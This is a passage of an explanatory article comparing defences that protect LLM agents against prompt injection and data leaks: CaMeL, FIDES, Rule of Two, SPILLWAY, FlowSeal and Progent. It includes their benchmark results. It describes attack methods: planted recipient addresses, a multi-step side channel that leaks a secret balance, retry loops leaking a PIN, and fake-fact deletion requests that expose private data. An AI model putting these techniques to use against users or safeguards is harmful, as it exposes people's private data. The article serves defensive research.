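For example, Alice and Bob may both read the meeting notes, but only Alice may read her price list. If she asks for a summary of both documents, only she may read the result, so the interpreter blocks emailing it to Bob, even if the summary contains nothing from the price list. Software can't tell which source influenced which words of a model's output, so the interpreter gives the whole output the tags of everything the model read.

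The interpreter consults a policy before each tool call. In CaMeL, a policy is a small function that receives the name of the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, and answers "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy for email would require a trusted address that belongs to someone who may read the attachment. If the document Bob wants is one he may already read, the values in Alice's program would have these tags:

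| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Anyone who can edit the notes | Alice, Bob |
| Title | The same people | Alice, Bob |
| Address | The same people | Alice, Bob |
| Document | Its writers, and whoever influenced the title | Alice, Bob |

The attacker's address fails both parts of the policy, because it comes from notes that other people can edit and its owner is not among the document's readers. The reader rule also helps if the attacker changes the title in the notes instead. If the notes name a salary file that only Alice may read, the interpreter will not send it to Bob. But if they name another document that Bob may read, the policy allows the interpreter to send him the wrong one.

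Bob's real address comes from the same notes as the false one, so both have the same source tag. The interpreter could look for the address among Alice's contacts. If it isn't there, the system has to ask Alice to approve it, even for an ordinary request with no attack. If the policy lets her approval override the tags, carelessly approving the false address would send the document to the attacker.

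### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL is designed so that text the agent reads cannot add a step to the program, and each step that uses a tool runs only if the policy allows it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, formally defines these properties as control-flow integrity and security with respect to a policy.

This kind of guarantee holds under repeated attempts, whereas a defence that only lowers the attack success rate is more likely to fail as attempts add up. If no line of the program forwards mail, an injected order to forward mail fails no matter how many wordings an attacker tries. Willison wrote that CaMeL was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees and did not rely on more AI.

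But the guarantee depends on the policy. A policy that allows email to any address gives no protection against a false address. The guarantee also assumes that the tags are correct and that the request really comes from the user. In the Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks on Copilot, the attacker's text arrived as the user's request. CaMeL's privileged model would have written a program to carry out that request, though the reader rule might still have kept the private data from leaving.

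*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results on the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, which nearly triples the cost of running the model.

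Seven percentage points is a modest loss, but other tests found larger ones. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They were promoting a competing design, and the banking set is small. But the strictest version of CaMeL also finished well under half of its ordinary tasks when Choi and colleagues tested it with forged data. Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap. The rest probably reflects how strict the policies were, so a usefulness figure for CaMeL is hard to interpret without knowing which policies were used.

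Dividing the work between the two models can also protect privacy when there is no attack. Only the quarantined model reads private files, and extracting a name or an address is easy enough for a small model on the user's own computer. If the quarantined model runs there, the company that runs the privileged model would see Alice's request but not her notes.

### Leaks through what a program does

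A side channel is a way for a program to reveal a secret through its behaviour, without sending the secret itself. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL.

In their example, an assistant manages a customer's account, and the customer's balance is secret. CaMeL correctly blocks a program that sends an email if the balance is above some threshold, because the arrival of the email would give the answer away. But the same test can be spread over several steps. Suppose the program has two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, which both start as true:

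1. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send the email.

If the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and the program skips the assignment in step 2. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value, so *rich* remains public and true, and the program sends the email. If the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and the program doesn't send the email. The recipient learns which side of the threshold the balance is on, although the program sent no value tagged as secret.

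The other leak comes from rerunning a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. One bit is seldom serious, but CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks tags, so nothing limits how many bits can leak. A four-digit PIN contains just over 13 bits, so 14 attempts could reveal it.

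Neither leak is easy to exploit, because the attacker doesn't write CaMeL's program. The user's request would have to produce a program with the structure the attack needs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* confirms that the multi-agent version of CaMeL also has the leak from skipped assignments, but this version avoids the other leak because it doesn't retry failed programs.

Garby and colleagues' remedy is a small programming language in which every operation carries tags along, with computer-checked proofs. An agent they built in it matched the usefulness of CaMeL without policy checks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its developers called producing one a "crucial direction" for further work.

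### False content, open-ended tasks and approvals

As in the dispute over the used camera, a tag can show that a claim came from the seller but not whether it is true. If the quarantined model repeats the seller's lie in a summary, the tags can stop software from using it to authorise a payment, but Alice may still believe the lie and act on it.

CaMeL also has to plan the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues separate tasks that one fixed sequence of tool calls can complete from tasks where the right calls depend on what the agent finds, such as completing everything due today in a to-do app. A model can't plan that work until something has read the list, and if strangers can add items to the list, they can influence the plan.

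A program can allow for some of this by including branches. Alice might ask the assistant to send a contract if the client accepts her offer by email, and a reminder otherwise. The content of the client's email then determines which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this "branch steering" and permits it. An outsider can choose only between actions that Alice has already planned, but the wrong one could still cost her money.

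Some researchers consider this loss of flexibility a valuable trade-off for security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper in which eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere support designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Someone must also write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system, and he doubts that ordinary users will do better. Each gap in a policy either blocks a task or triggers a request for approval, and people who get many requests start approving them without reading them. Experts make mistakes too, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

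Having a language model write the policies would save people the work, but the model can get them wrong. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, measured the effect of such errors with a system called CoDA. It runs on diffusion language models, which draft a whole output at once and then revise it repeatedly. At each revision, CoDA forces fields such as a document's recipient to take a permitted value. When the researchers supplied correct policies, none of the attacks succeeded, including the adaptive ones. When a language model chose the policy from the user's request, the protection depended on how accurately it chose.

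### Four other ways to draw the line

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is the design most similar to CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers and needs no special software. Two other systems track less than CaMeL does. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) checks an action's destination. FlowSeal, presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), protects records that belong to a particular person.

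| Design | What it labels | What it blocks | Reported usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Messages, tool results and variables, by trust and permitted readers | Consequential tool calls chosen after reading untrusted text; data sent to people who may not read it | 6.3% below a basic agent, with policy checks off |
| Rule of Two | A whole session, by three properties | Unsupervised work in a session with all three | Not measured |
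| SPILLWAY | Addresses, accounts and other destinations, by the kind of field they came from | Actions aimed at a destination found only in free text, unless an exception applies | 52.2% of ordinary tasks, against 54.0% undefended |
| FlowSeal | Private records, by owner | Messages and edits that reveal a record to someone the owner has not approved | 72.4% of harmless requests, against 75.9% for the best alternative |

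The percentages come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

**FIDES.** Once an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, and a strict policy would forbid it to do anything important for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Unlike Willison's 2023 design, FIDES hides a result only if reading that result would add a restriction, so the model can still read trusted material.

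If the model needs information from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model that is restricted to answering in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, and a policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action because an attacker can manipulate only one bit. The attacker can still cause harm with that bit if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

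With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but attacks worked on it as they did on other agents when the policies were off. Costa and colleagues also report that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 percent more on the reasoning model o1. The basic agent was presumably subject to the same policies, since FIDES did slightly worse than a basic agent without them, so the gain is over a cruder way of enforcing the policies rather than over an undefended agent.

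FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows of secret data. Someone who can watch the order of its tool calls may still infer something about that data, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing or message size. FIDES also checks policies just before tool calls and by default treats a reply to the user as harmless. In Ana's case, the reply leaked data because her display fetched a picture from an address in the summary. Costa and colleagues note that developers can move the check to cover replies, but they would first have to realise that the display can send data out.

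Meta's **Rule of Two** uses the three properties of the lethal trifecta, widened to cover sensitive systems and the ability to change things. An agent that has all three in one session needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. A developer could avoid this requirement for a mail assistant by accepting mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data out of the assistant's reach, or limiting new messages to trusted recipients.

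Developers can apply this rule at the design stage, without an interpreter or tags. But it treats the session as a single unit, so one untrusted web page restricts what the agent may do for the rest of the session. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The rule does not cover false information in an answer, and Meta warns that a user may approve a request without checking it. Meta offers worked examples but no measurements.

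**SPILLWAY.** Tools return some facts in fields with a fixed purpose. A mail service, for example, gives the sender's address in one field and the message in another, and an attacker normally writes only the message. SPILLWAY accepts a destination if the user named it or a tool returned it in a field meant for destinations, provided it does not also appear in free text. The agent can plan as it goes, so SPILLWAY suits tasks that CaMeL handles badly.

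Under this rule, SPILLWAY refuses Alice's request because Bob's address is in the text of the notes, just as it refuses a false address. Lim and colleagues give almost the same example. They add a second language model that can overturn a refusal if the user's request implied that recipient, so the decision on requests like Alice's again depends on a model's judgement. A filter also removes text that looks like planted instructions, and the second model is not allowed to approve a destination from the removed text. Without the filter, the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked to pay a bill.

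In tests with three models in AgentDojo's four workplaces, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 30.5 percent of attempts on undefended agents and never with SPILLWAY. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 41.7 to 47.4 percent because the filter removed text that would have distracted the agent. In timed runs on one model, SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task. These results are weaker evidence because the filter has a rule for the exact markers that the benchmark puts around its standard attack. However, the attack also never succeeded on the one model where Lim and colleagues tested the destination check without the filter. The check does not address harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient.

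**FlowSeal.** Shim and colleagues studied outsiders who get private information by asking for it, without any prompt injection. In one attack, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing, but the outsider learns that the remaining facts are true. This attack exposed 75.6 percent of the private items when the only protection was a system prompt with strict rules about consent, and 2.3 percent with FlowSeal. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the same attack exposed 34.7 percent of the items with another defence and none with FlowSeal.

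FlowSeal's software intercepts every outgoing message and shared edit. If the owner has not approved the recipient, a separate model compares the content with the private records and outputs "safe" or "blocked". Nothing the outsider says can prevent this comparison, but the model that makes it can be wrong, and FlowSeal's formal guarantee does not cover such errors. When Shim and colleagues removed the interception, the leak rate in an attack disguised as collaborative writing rose from 0.5 to 28.4 percent.

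The usefulness figure in the table comes from requests that needed no private data. When the owner was willing to share a record, FlowSeal delivered 32.7 percent of the items, compared with 61 to 86 percent under other defences, apparently because the agent asked for consent less often. It also took 37 percent longer than an undefended agent. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model because planted instructions might make the agent give out data without triggering FlowSeal's checks, so their results should not count as evidence that FlowSeal stops prompt injection. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES's enforcement as a check in ordinary software, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model.

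### Tests by attackers who know the design

Developers tested these systems mostly on fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve other defences also looked strong when tested this way, until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Few researchers have checked whether rules enforced in software are harder to beat than classifiers, though they should be, because rewording an injected instruction doesn't change which actions a rule permits.

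Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and the values it may pass to them. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent cut the average success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They say this is consistent with such rules being harder to attack, but not proof of it. They tested only one hand-written attack designed for Progent, on a weak model, and it may have been a poor attack, since it did worse than the fixed ones.

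Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY against more varied attacks, though none that could learn from its responses. They replayed texts from PISmith, the attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded 56.8 percent of the time on an undefended agent and 0.6 percent with SPILLWAY. They also replayed injections that another automated attacker had refined against Progent, and none of the 389 attempts worked. With a set refined against the defence DRIFT, 1.4 percent of attempts worked. They acknowledge that SPILLWAY's exceptions and the model that can overturn refusals should still be tested by an adaptive attacker. They did not compare SPILLWAY with CaMeL.

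FlowSeal's hardest tests were attacks that Shim and colleagues had designed to beat prompt-based defences. They suggested but did not try a more direct challenge, in which an attacker splits one private fact across several messages that each look harmless. Nasr and colleagues attacked other defences, but not CaMeL.

An attacker who adapts to CaMeL or FIDES would do better to look for mistakes in the labels and policies than to reword an injected instruction. The attacker could look for a trusted source that strangers can edit, or an approved destination that passes data on, as Microsoft's own services did in EchoLeak. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A useful test would therefore let attackers work against a real company's labels, policies and approval requests, and would include the people who answer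 those requests.
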